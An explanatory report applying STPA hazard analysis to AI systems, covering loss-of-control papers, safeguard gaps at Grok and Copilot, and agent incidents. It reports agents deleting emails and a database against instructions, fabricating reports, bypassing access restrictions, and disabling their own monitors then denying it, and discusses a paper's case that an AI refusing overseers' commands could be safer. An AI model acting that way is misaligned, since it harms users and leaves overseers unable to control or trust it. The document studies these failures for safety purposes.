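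The row for unwanted commands is the least intuitive, because the analyst must look for a command that the controller never sent. Thomas illustrates it with the Mars Polar Lander. The real spacecraft was lost after a false touchdown signal, which belongs in the feedback class. In the hypothetical control-path version, the engine controller correctly sends no shutdown command while the lander is in the air, but the lander receives one. In the process version, the engines receive no such command and stop anyway, perhaps because they ran out of fuel.

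These versions matter when engineers choose a remedy. Thomas suggests two for when the controller ignores correct feedback: software that blocks engine shutdown without a current landing signal, or a mechanical lock that prevents shutdown before the lander is on the ground. The software would not stop a stray command that entered further along the control path. A suitably placed lock could, but neither remedy would prevent a shutdown caused by running out of fuel.

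Thomas also lists causes that experts have identified on real projects. Another controller may send the command. Equipment may store an old command and carry it out later, as with the aircraft bomb bay door that closed on a maintenance worker hours after the order. A controller may also mark a command "ignore" when no one has checked that the receiving equipment recognizes the mark. For each class, analysts have to consider causes where something breaks and causes where everything works as specified.

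The analyst starts with the broad scenario and looks for a solution before going into detail. If a mechanical lock would prevent every stray shutdown, there may be no need to list all the ways one could happen. Without such a solution, the analyst asks people who know the system well to explain how the scenario could happen. Thomas reports that on one real project they did this in under 15 minutes for each scenario class shown.

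### Does the newer method find more?

Thomas claims that the method gives analysts more guidance, produces less repetitive results, works better on very complex systems and depends less on who does the analysis. Reviewers can also use it to see where an analysis has gaps. However, it has more rules and takes longer to teach and learn. Thomas says it is unclear whether an analysis takes longer, and that some take less time.

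The claim about gaps is logically sound because the broad classes of failure cover every possibility. If the brakes do not slow the aircraft after landing, either the computer did not send the command, or it did and the brakes did not receive it, or they received it and did not respond properly. A reviewer can check that the analysis covers all three, which is why Thomas thinks the structure could support mathematical proofs of coverage. But such a proof would cover only the broad classes, not every cause within them. "The brakes did not receive it" could have dozens of causes, and an analyst who thought of only one would still have filled in that part of the table.

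The evidence that the method finds more comes mostly from experience using it. Thomas lists 14 applications since 2016, in fields including nuclear power, spacecraft, cars and software, and reports that all of them found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. The discoveries included catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had passed certification but were not yet in operation, and software flaws that would have caused large outages about a week later.

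These results are a good reason to try the method, but they don't show that it is better than the old one. At least 11 of the 14 applications are MIT theses or reports, or have Thomas as an author. Analysts who examine a complex system a second time will often find something new, whatever method they use, so a fair comparison would have two teams analyze the same system for the same number of hours, one with the old method and one with the new. Thomas gives no figures from such a comparison.

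### An order to keep customer records inside the firm

The questions also apply to software and AI. Suppose a firm's AI assistant can read the customer database, write emails and upload files. The head of data protection forbids it to send customer records outside the firm. An engineer turns this order into a setting on the firm's gateway, a program that runs on four servers and checks outgoing messages and files.

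The head of data protection is the controller, the gateway is the actuator, and the controlled process is the assistant's handling of customer records. The control path includes the engineer as well as the software. A ban is awkward to analyze because it requires that something not happen, so it helps to restate it as an action: the gateway must block any attempt by the assistant to send a customer record outside.

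The analysis starts with the decision to give the order. The head of data protection might never give it because nobody has told them that the assistant can now read the database. The firm could require its engineers to report any change in the assistant's access before it takes effect, and test this by requesting new access in a trial system and checking whether the report arrives. The table covers cases in which the order was correct and given in time, and lists the handbook's ten cases in the same sequence as before.

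| Question | What could go wrong | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gateway receive the order? | One of the four servers misses the new setting | Only servers with the current setting may handle the assistant's traffic | Leave the setting off one server and check that it gets no traffic |
| Does the gateway respond? | It records violations but lets them through | It must be in blocking mode whenever the assistant can read customer records | Send a made-up record to an outside address and check that it does not arrive |
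| Does the block affect the assistant's traffic? | File uploads bypass the gateway | Every route out of the firm must go through the gateway | Try every tool the assistant has, and repeat when someone adds one |
| Does the order arrive undistorted? | The engineer defines "customer records" as database files, which leaves out pasted text | The head of data protection must approve the definition | Have the gateway and the head of data protection classify the same 100 samples |
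| Does the gateway respond properly? | It releases any message that takes more than two seconds to check | It must hold each message until the check is finished | Slow down the check and see whether messages wait |
| Does the block have the right effect? | The gateway removes an attachment but leaves a preview of it in the email | It must stop the whole message | Attach a made-up record and inspect anything that arrives |
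| Could the gateway block something without an order? | An old rule stops records from reaching the firm's own fraud team | Every rule in the gateway must match a current order | Send the fraud team a made-up record and check that it arrives |
| Does blocking keep the records inside? | A supplier can open the folder where the assistant saves its drafts | No outsider may have access to the assistant's folders | Log in as the supplier and look for a made-up record |
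| Does the assistant respond properly to a block? | It rewrites the record in a form the gateway does not recognize | After a block, it must stop the task and ask a person | Block a trial task and watch what the assistant does next |
| Could it look as if the block had worked when it had not? | The email system is down, so no messages leave at all | Each test must include a permitted message that should get through | Disconnect email and check that the test reports a fault |

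Thomas's method adds timing and duration. The order might be given on time but take effect late, because the servers load new settings only at midnight. Or the servers might load the new setting at once but apply it only to new conversations, leaving open ones under the old setting. The block might also end too soon, working for a month until a server restarts with its original settings. The firm could require the setting to apply within five minutes, include open conversations and survive a restart. Engineers could test all three requirements by changing the setting during a conversation, trying to send a made-up record in that conversation five minutes later, and then restarting the server and trying again.

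Several of these requirements have drawbacks. For example, if the gateway must hold messages until it has checked them, a fault in the checking software will stop urgent email. The firm might accept this for messages from the assistant but not for those written by employees. STPA does not estimate how likely each problem is, so the firm needs other information to decide which requirements to meet first.

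The questions also don't contain facts about the firm, so somebody has to know that a supplier can open the drafts folder, just as somebody has to know how fast an aircraft climbs at high altitude.

### How an AI might not carry out a command

Researchers have started asking these questions about real types of AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025) covers a person controlling a system that contains an AI. Possible commands include changing the AI's instructions, replacing the model, adding safeguards to its programming interface and shutting it down. These commands may pass through ordinary network equipment or teams of people, so they are subject to ordinary delays and transmission errors.

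The paper gives four reasons the AI itself might not carry out a command. The AI may understand the system's purpose better than the person does, its designers may have trained it for only part of that purpose, it may rank the goals differently, or it may have goals of its own. The AI might also manipulate the check that verifies who is giving the command and treat the real controller as an impostor.

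The first reason could make refusal the safer response. In the paper's invented example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag chat messages about planned bombings. The overseers order it to flag every message that contains a certain term. The agent does not, because the term is common and the false alarms would overwhelm the staff who check them. Forcing the change through could make a missed threat more likely. As with a pilot who departs from a collision warning, an analyst still has to ask whether the command should have been carried out.

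The paper lists an AI with its own goals both as a process that does not execute commands and as a cause of unsafe control actions. The two entries concern different commands. The first covers an instruction that the AI ignores. In the second, people leave the AI running because they believe it is obedient, and their failure to give the shutdown command is the unsafe control action. An analyst needs both entries, since better obedience tests could prompt people to shut the AI down but would not make it follow the instruction.

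*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) applies Thomas's four classes to a coding agent inside a company that develops AI. A language model generated about 250 scenarios, which were too detailed to be useful, so the researchers used a second instance of the model to group them into 35 general ones. Seven of these concern the control path and nine the controlled process, so an analyst who considered only decisions and feedback would have missed nearly half. The proportion depends on how the model grouped the scenarios and does not measure how often commands to AI systems fail.

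Software engineers would recognize some of the control-path scenarios. In one, a company withdraws the agent's permissions, but a login issued before the change still works. In another, a stop command goes to the wrong copy of the agent. In a third, the shutdown procedure relies on the agent's cooperation, but the agent has stopped responding.

The process scenarios cover what happens after the command arrives. In one, the agent stops, but other programs it started keep running. In another, it stops while replacing a set of files, after deleting the old ones and before writing the new ones. In the second case, the command worked as designed, and stopping caused the damage. A test that checks only whether the agent has stopped would count both as successes, so tests should also check which programs are still running and what state the files are in.

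### Commands that come too late for an AI

Both papers treat speed as a hazard. According to the December paper, if an AI acts much faster than its human controllers, they may have to predict what it will do instead of reacting to it, and may predict poorly. In the paper's intelligence agency example, the delay is longer. The overseers decide to update what the agent looks for, but testing and approval take time, and the agent misses threats in newer coded language until the update is in place.

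The June paper proposes the constraint that the time people need to detect a problem and intervene must be shorter than the AI's "operational velocity" for any safety-relevant action. As written, this compares a time with a speed, so nobody could test it directly. A testable version would require people to detect and stop a harmful action within the time budget, before its effects become serious or irreversible.

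The paper's figures show why this is difficult. In its description of a typical developer, based on public documents, people review a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. If an agent finishes a code change and other systems start using it ten minutes later, the review comes 20 minutes too late, even if the reviewer notices the problem immediately. Some agents also work for hours or a whole day, and if monitoring starts only when the session ends, a harmful action in the first minute may go unreviewed for that long. The paper proposes slowing the agent down or holding back its output until the reviewers catch up. This lengthens the time to harm, but the agent loses some of the speed that made it useful.

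Late commands also show why a scenario's class matters. In the paper's main example, an oversight team stops an agent after it has produced harmful output. The paper attributes the delay to slow approval procedures and late feedback. Both delay the command before anyone sends it, so a faster stop mechanism would not help. The full list of scenarios adds a cause in the process, where automated systems had already picked up the harmful output when the stop arrived. In that case, the company would need a way to recall the output as well as stop the agent.

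A stop can also fail because nobody is responsible for ordering one. The paper found that public documents name an executive-level safety team that can authorize temporary deployment before a full audit, but do not identify who can pause or restrict a model. It notes that companies may have assigned this responsibility internally without publishing it.

### Have the AI studies been tested?

Neither paper tested its findings against real incidents. The December paper worked through only its invented example and left out systems with several interacting agents. It describes its table of causes as preliminary and incomplete. The June paper analyzed a generic developer reconstructed from public documents. It says that the hazards have not been confirmed in practice, and does not rank them because there is no public data on how often they occur. It also warns that using a language model may have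 skewed which scenarios the researchers considered.

The findings are therefore most useful as questions to ask about a particular system. Some need little further evidence to answer, since any company can check whether an old login still works after the company withdraws a permission. Others, such as whether an AI takes evasive action when it detects a shutdown signal, depend on how a particular model behaves, which a diagram cannot show.

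In a stronger test, analysts would get a description of an AI system as it was before an incident and try to find the cause without being told what happened. Leveson and Thomas report that some comparisons of STPA with older methods worked this way, and that only STPA found the cause of the accident. They refer readers to workshop presentations for the details. A test on AI should also count the scenarios the analysts produce, because a list of 250 could include the right cause and still be too long for anyone to act on.

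Such tests need records that outsiders rarely see. The June paper recommends that developers track how long they take to intervene after an alert and how many exceptions they make to their restrictions on agents. It suggests publishing summary figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help someone evade the controls.

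## AI safety policies that software does not enforce

A company that runs an AI model can decide what the model must not do, but the decision has no effect until engineers build it into the software everywhere people use the model. In STAMP's terms, the company is the controller, its policy is the control action, and the filters and settings are the actuators. The controlled process is what the model does for its users.

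### From a written rule to a working filter

Suppose a company decides that its image generator must not undress people in photographs. The table follows this decision through five steps.

| Step | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | "No sexualized images of real people" | The rule does not define "sexualized" or say which products it covers |
| Technical specification | Reject a request if the photo shows a real person and the user asks for less clothing | Users ask for "beach clothes", or name a famous person instead of uploading a photo |
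| Filter or configuration | A second model checks each request and each finished image | The filter has a bug, or lets requests through when it is overloaded |
| Release to each surface | Engineers connect the filter to every product | One product still runs without it |
| Check on live behavior | Staff send forbidden requests to the running service | They test only the website, or only on launch day |

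A deployment surface is any way for people or programs to reach the model, such as an app, a website, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests directly. Companies keep adding surfaces, so a filter that once covered all of them may later miss a new one.

One uncovered surface can matter more than its share of the traffic suggests. If a filter works on five of six equally busy surfaces, it stops about five-sixths of the people who break the rule without thinking, but people determined to get the forbidden image will try the one without a filter.

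### Grok and photographs of real people, January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use inside Musk's social network X or on a separate website or app. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

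X first limited image editing to paying subscribers. According to TechSpot, this stopped free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, by long-pressing a picture in the X app, or in Grok's own app.

In mid-January, X's safety team announced two stricter limits, which DW quotes. Grok's public account, which answers when users tag it in a post, would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Outside that account, X would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

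| Surface | Ban on editing | Block where such images are illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | Yes | Yes |
| Grok inside X | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Grok's own website and app | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Outsiders noticed the gap almost immediately. Matthews (2026) reported on January 15 that X's announcement did not mention Grok's standalone site. Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics could still upload a photo there and have Grok put the person in a bikini.

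Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters tested how often Grok complied when they gave it fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the detailed results. On January 14–16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and in 31 of those 45 cases it had been warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. The reporters began a second round five days after first asking the companies for comment, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests on January 27–28.

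The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with so few requests the fall could be due to chance. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked if they had changed anything. When given the same or nearly identical requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused them all, so refusing them was technically feasible.

*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports another analysis from mid-January, which found that most of the content people made with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. This finding is weaker evidence about the safeguards because it does not show how many requests Grok refused.

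The limits seem to have had some effect where X applied them, since Reuters found that the public account no longer produced the images in the same numbers. The rest of the gap remained for at least two weeks, and neither company told Reuters of a fix. X later let users protect their own photos, but Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* reports that this blocks only edits requested by tagging Grok in a reply. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such images were still on Grok's platform. Some of them may have been old, so the report is weaker evidence of what Grok would still generate.

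The British regulator, Ofcom, faced a similar legal limit. It opened an investigation into X on January 12. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes Ofcom's plan to test Grok on X with its own accounts in February and March. But Digital Policy Alert also reports that Ofcom decided existing law did not let it investigate images created by Grok as a standalone tool. The investigation of X was still open in October.

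### Copilot and the confidential emails, early 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search and summarize an organization's emails and documents. To keep it away from sensitive material, staff put a label such as "Confidential" on an email or file, and administrators write a data loss prevention rule that tells Copilot not to process anything with that label. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a label does nothing if no rule for Copilot checks for it. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* explains that rules for Copilot are separate from those for email, file storage and Teams. Administrators may wrongly assume that their existing rules are enough.

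Microsoft planned to extend the Copilot rules to labeled emails between June and September 2025. On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was still summarizing confidential emails. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a February 3 advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labeled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected.

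The repair was reaching customers by February 10, 20 days after the first report. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know when the fault began, but it could have lasted about eight months if it dates from the first release of the email rule. Microsoft also did not say how many organizations the fault affected, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*. England's National Health Service posted the notice on its support site but said patient information had not been exposed, according to McMahon's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*.

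In a statement to ITPro for *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorized to see. The harm is limited because the emails were the user's own, but Copilot could still put confidential text into an answer that the user passes on without realizing where it came from. Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact", which is true only in the sense that the customers' rules were still in their settings. Those rules were the command, and the software that should have carried them out was skipping two folders.

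The failure was easy to miss because a summary that draws on a confidential draft looks like any other summary. An Office365ITPros writer ran an affected organization's system and learned of the problem only from a reader's comment. The writer then sent a labeled email about a made-up "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. By then the fix had arrived, and Copilot found the message but would not reveal its contents. The writer points out that confidential messages normally end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have run the same test before release.

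Some other gaps are in the specification itself. According to Microsoft's documentation, the label rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and the software cannot scan files that users upload with a question. If Copilot summarizes a confidential calendar invitation, the software is working as Microsoft specified, although the administrator who wrote the rule may not have expected it.

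### Old instructions return to Grok, July 2025

Grok's public account on X receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before it reads a post. By July 2025, xAI had decided to stop using some of them. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code that fed into Grok brought them back at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The old instructions, like the disused trading function at Knight Capital, had been harmless until another change made them active.

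xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that one outdated instruction led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. Users could see the failure as it happened because the replies were public. The update that caused it was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the account's replies. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

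xAI blamed the update and said that the underlying language model was not at fault. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a flaw in the model but could also describe the effect of an instruction to mirror posts. Only xAI can settle this. Outsiders can read the published prompt, but they can't see the code that decides which instructions Grok receives.

The repair also left another way for the same behavior to occur. A week later, xAI explained that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler" because it had no surname, searched the web, and found the jokes about the earlier incident (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI changed the prompts again.

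### One model, different safeguards

Researchers have compared the same models across surfaces. The differences can be large, but they don't all point the same way.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit, found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was much smaller, and the app behaved worse than the API. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) tested whether four models would check on a person's safety. All four did so in at least one app or voice interface, but none did in thirty responses through the API. With only thirty responses, the true API rate could still be as high as about 10 percent.

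*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudoscientific claim, with higher scores meaning more support.

| Model | Score through the API | Score on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | 75.0 | 0 in 13 of 15 runs, 40 and 42 in the others |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.7 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | 15.0 | 35.7 |

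Anyone who tested Grok only through the API would have concluded that nothing changed in those three months. Gemini's scores show that the website is not always more cautious than the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) also found that, overall, four models tended to flatter and agree with users more in their consumer apps.

Developers can't easily reproduce an app in the laboratory. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on accuracy through the API than through the app. Changing the API's prompts and settings to imitate the app did not reliably close the gap.

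A model's safeguards can weaken further when it is built into an agent, which can take actions as well as write text. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that attacks on an agent called DrugAgent had a success rate 70 percentage points higher than attacks on the same model alone. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested 2,304 prompts and found that models refused unsafe requests in text but still carried them out with a tool. In some cases, a model carried out up to 66 percent of the requests it had refused in chat.

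Sometimes the difference comes from a filter around the model. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates refusals by the system, which returns an error or no output, from refusals that the model writes. It found no working filters in the open-source image models it tested. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave biology research prompts to 18 models and found that Anthropic's API was much more likely to refuse than any other provider's. Nearly all of these refusals had the same reason code, which suggests that the API's safety layer sent a standard response rather than the model judging each prompt.

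None of these differences proves that a policy failed, because a company might deliberately leave its API with fewer safeguards so that developers can add their own. To show a failure of execution, a study has to compare behavior with a rule that was supposed to apply to the interface being tested.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) made this kind of comparison for two AI systems, using software to check them against the EU's AI Act. The software found eight problems in a chatbot and four in a program that wrote 3,500 marketing texts a day, none of which had been flagged in the existing documents. For instance, the marketing program was publicly described as generating text with AI, but its texts lacked the machine-readable mark that the law requires. A manual audit found the same problems, but took 72 hours for the chatbot, compared with 18 using the software. Two systems are too few to show how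 common such gaps are.

### A fault in the software or a gap in the rule?

When a product does something its maker said it would not do, the software may have failed to enforce the rule, or the rule may never have been precise enough to enforce. Users see the same result either way, but investigators can look for evidence of which of these happened.

| Evidence | Points to a fault in execution | Points to a gap in the rule |
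|---|---|---|
| The rule as written before the incident | It clearly covers the case | It does not mention the case, or has two reasonable readings |
| Where the failures occur | In places the rule treats no differently, such as one email folder | Along a boundary in the wording, such as one company's products |
| Tests | Engineers could have written one, and the product would have failed it | Nobody could say what the right result was |
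| Repair | The software changes and the rule stays the same | Somebody has to make a new decision |

The Copilot failure is an execution fault by all four tests. The rule covered labeled emails in every folder, a simple check would have caught the failure, and Microsoft fixed it without asking customers to change their rules. The July 2025 Grok incident also looks like an execution fault, if xAI's account is accurate.

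The January 2026 case is mostly a gap in the rule, because the announced limits did not mention the standalone website and app. Some of it may have been faulty execution. TechSpot reports that X's geographic block applied in Britain, and some of the Reuters reporters were there. If one of them got a bikini image from Grok inside X, the block failed, but the same image from Grok's own website would have broken no announced limit. Reuters does not separate its results by country or by whether Grok was used inside X, so it is not possible to tell from its figures how many requests the block should have stopped.

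Vergnolle argues instead that xAI's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If so, the failure was in xAI's decisions. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. A team that small could also have missed a surface by accident. The second Reuters test is stronger evidence of a decision, since the reporters had already asked the companies about the problem and Grok still complied with two-thirds of the requests. By then the gap was no longer an oversight, although five days may have been too short to build and release a good filter.

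Some rules can't currently be enforced, even when a company or institution tries. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examines rules that let scientists use AI to polish their peer reviews but not to write them. Existing detectors can't reliably distinguish AI-polished reviews from AI-written ones.

A complete ban is easier to test. ICML, a machine learning conference, had some of its 2026 reviewers agree not to use AI, then hid instructions in the papers it sent them that would make a language model put two particular phrases in the review. This caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. The method would not have caught anyone who typed a summary of the paper into a chatbot, but it gave the organizers clear evidence that reviewers had broken the ban.

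### What it costs to close the gaps

The most direct remedy for uneven coverage is to put the filter at a single point that every request must pass. Microsoft moved in this direction in 2026. The service that enforced the label rule in Office apps had looked up each file's label through the file's address in Microsoft's online storage, so the rule did not apply to files saved on a laptop, which had no such address. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced that Word, Excel and PowerPoint would instead pass the label directly to the service, wherever the file was. In October, Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reported that one label setting now blocked every feature in those programs that analyzes a file's content.

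If a bad update makes a shared filter too lenient, every surface that uses it becomes unsafe at once, and if the update makes it too strict, legitimate work stops on all of them. A single setting for all content analysis may also turn off features that the organization wanted to keep. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot control the filters on other people's computers.

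A company can only protect the surfaces it knows about, so it needs an inventory of them. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act never mentioned Grok, even though X had built it into the network. An inventory is easy to draw up but hard to maintain, because every team has to report new products before release. It works best if unlisted products cannot connect to the model, although this will delay some launches. Listing a surface also does not protect it. Microsoft plans to keep sensitive but unlabeled files out of answers from Copilot Cowork, a newer product, but that control is not due until January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

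Tests on the live service can find gaps whatever their cause. The number of tests depends on the fault. For Copilot, one labeled email in each folder would probably have been enough. If a filter lets through 5 percent of forbidden requests at random, testers need 59 requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one get through:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

With six surfaces, that makes 354 requests, which the company has to repeat after every significant change. Someone also has to judge the results. In the Reuters tests, 24 requests did not produce the image, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error or showed a different person, so the reporters could not always tell a working safeguard from a malfunction. Testers also cannot try everything a filter has to stop, because making some of the images would be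 a crime.

Finally, a company can have its product refuse requests whenever the filter is unavailable. A filter that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Refusing requests during that time interrupts service, but continuing without the filter leaves customers unprotected, and an attacker who can overload the filter can choose when that happens.

Refusal protects users only when the software can tell that the check did not happen. It would probably not have prevented the Copilot email fault, because the software skipped two folders without registering an error. It could have protected the files on laptops if Copilot had refused every file whose label the service could not look up. But most of those files were probably harmless, and users could not have used Copilot on any of them until Microsoft changed how the service read the labels.

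## Instructions to AI agents that are lost or reinterpreted

Many of the rules people give AI agents are sentences, such as "ask me before you delete anything", that no filter enforces. The agent has to read them, work out what they cover and apply them to its own actions.

An agent consists of a language model and a program that lets the model act. The program gives the model a block of text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has read so far. The model may respond with a command to a tool, such as one to delete a particular email. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends the text back to the model for the next step. This cycle can repeat thousands of times in a long task.

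An AI agent is an actuator for the user and a controller for the inbox or database it works on. Its process model is mostly the text in its context. The agent is usually also the user's main source of feedback, because it reports what it has done. Like a human subordinate, it may interpret an order in an unexpected way, but it can also lose the order completely between one step and the next.

### Four ways an instruction can fail

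An investigator can start with the text the model had in front of it when it acted.

| Failure | What the text contained | Invented example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lost the instruction | No trace of it | A summary of a long session leaves out "ask first" | Have the program add the instruction again at every step |
| Something outweighed it | The instruction and a competing one | The user says "keep this private", but a file says "publish the results" | Rank the sources of instructions |
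| The agent read it too broadly | The instruction, which its writer meant for something else | "Don't send any messages" leads the agent to turn off a fire alarm | State what the instruction applies to |
| The agent understood it but did not follow it | The instruction, clear and unopposed | The agent edits a file it has just described as locked | Remove the agent's access to the file |

A saved copy of the text given to the model is enough to show that an instruction was missing. The other three failures are harder to tell apart because they depend on how the model weighed that text. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help. An explanation the user requests afterward is much weaker evidence, because the model writes it to fit the conversation, including the user's complaint.

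### The inbox that was too big

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her main email inbox. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway. Over about three minutes she sent it messages such as "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it stopped only when she ran to the computer hosting it and killed all the processes there.

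Yue's posts and screenshots are good evidence that this happened, but the extent of the damage is less certain. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

Yue blames compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so when a session exceeds that limit, the program replaces older text with a shorter summary. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

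Some invented figures show why a trial might not reveal this problem. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an email takes up 300. A test inbox of 100 emails needs 30,000 tokens, so the instruction stays in the window throughout. An inbox of 5,000 emails needs 1.5 million, which forces about seven compactions. If each summary has a 95 percent chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that it survives them all is

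0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

The agent would lose the instruction in about 30 percent of such sessions, no matter how reliably it obeyed the instructions it could see. Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox.

Her explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. If she did miss one, it could have encouraged the agent to act once the order to wait was gone. Compaction also doesn't explain why the later orders to stop had no effect, since Yue had only just sent them. The agent afterward told her "I violated it", but this doesn't show that the rule was still in the text when it deleted the emails, because Yue had just reminded it of the rule.

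### A code freeze that froze nothing

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes to the software. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live production database without asking.

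Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "Unacceptable", according to Dhaka Stream. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, but Masad said there were backups, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered databases. Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data. The agent therefore failed first as an actuator and then as a source of feedback. A false report that data cannot be recovered can cause further harm if it keeps the owner from trying to restore it.

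The agent appears to have understood the instruction but not followed it. It later said that it had "panicked" and disregarded clear directives, but that statement is weak evidence, as OpenClaw's apology was. Without a record of the text the model had when it acted, nobody outside Replit can rule out that the freeze instruction was no longer in that text.

Either way, the freeze seems to have existed only as words in a conversation. In many software companies, a freeze also means that the system rejects changes. Lemkin had reason to doubt that his instruction was working even before the deletion. In a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he described the agent as "constantly ignoring code freezes". Each earlier violation was a sign that the order was not taking effect, but the consequences were mild enough to tolerate while the agent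 was changing only code.

According to the same article, Replit responded by separating databases and making rollback safer. An agent that works on a development copy and has no access to the live database can still ignore a freeze, but it can delete only the copy. This separation protects the live database whichever of the four failures occurred, so it is useful when nobody can establish the cause.

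### What the developers found in their own agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a similar problem with a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Researchers told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the chat service the company uses. The experiment was based on a public project whose instructions told participants to submit results on GitHub, a public website for code. The model followed the project's instructions, although OpenAI had set restrictions to prevent outside access. Earlier models had given up on the submission when they met those restrictions.

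In this case, one instruction outweighed another. The project's instructions described how outsiders usually submit their work, and nobody at OpenAI had told the model to treat them as orders. But both instructions reached the model as text about where to post results, and it had to judge which had more authority. The Russian crew over Germany in 2002 faced a similar choice between air traffic control and their collision warning, and a later rule established which takes priority.

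In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had instructions not to send messages while it searched the company's Slack history. It later treated this as a reason to suppress automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent was moving a program to a new setup and removed its monitor to match the version it was copying. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

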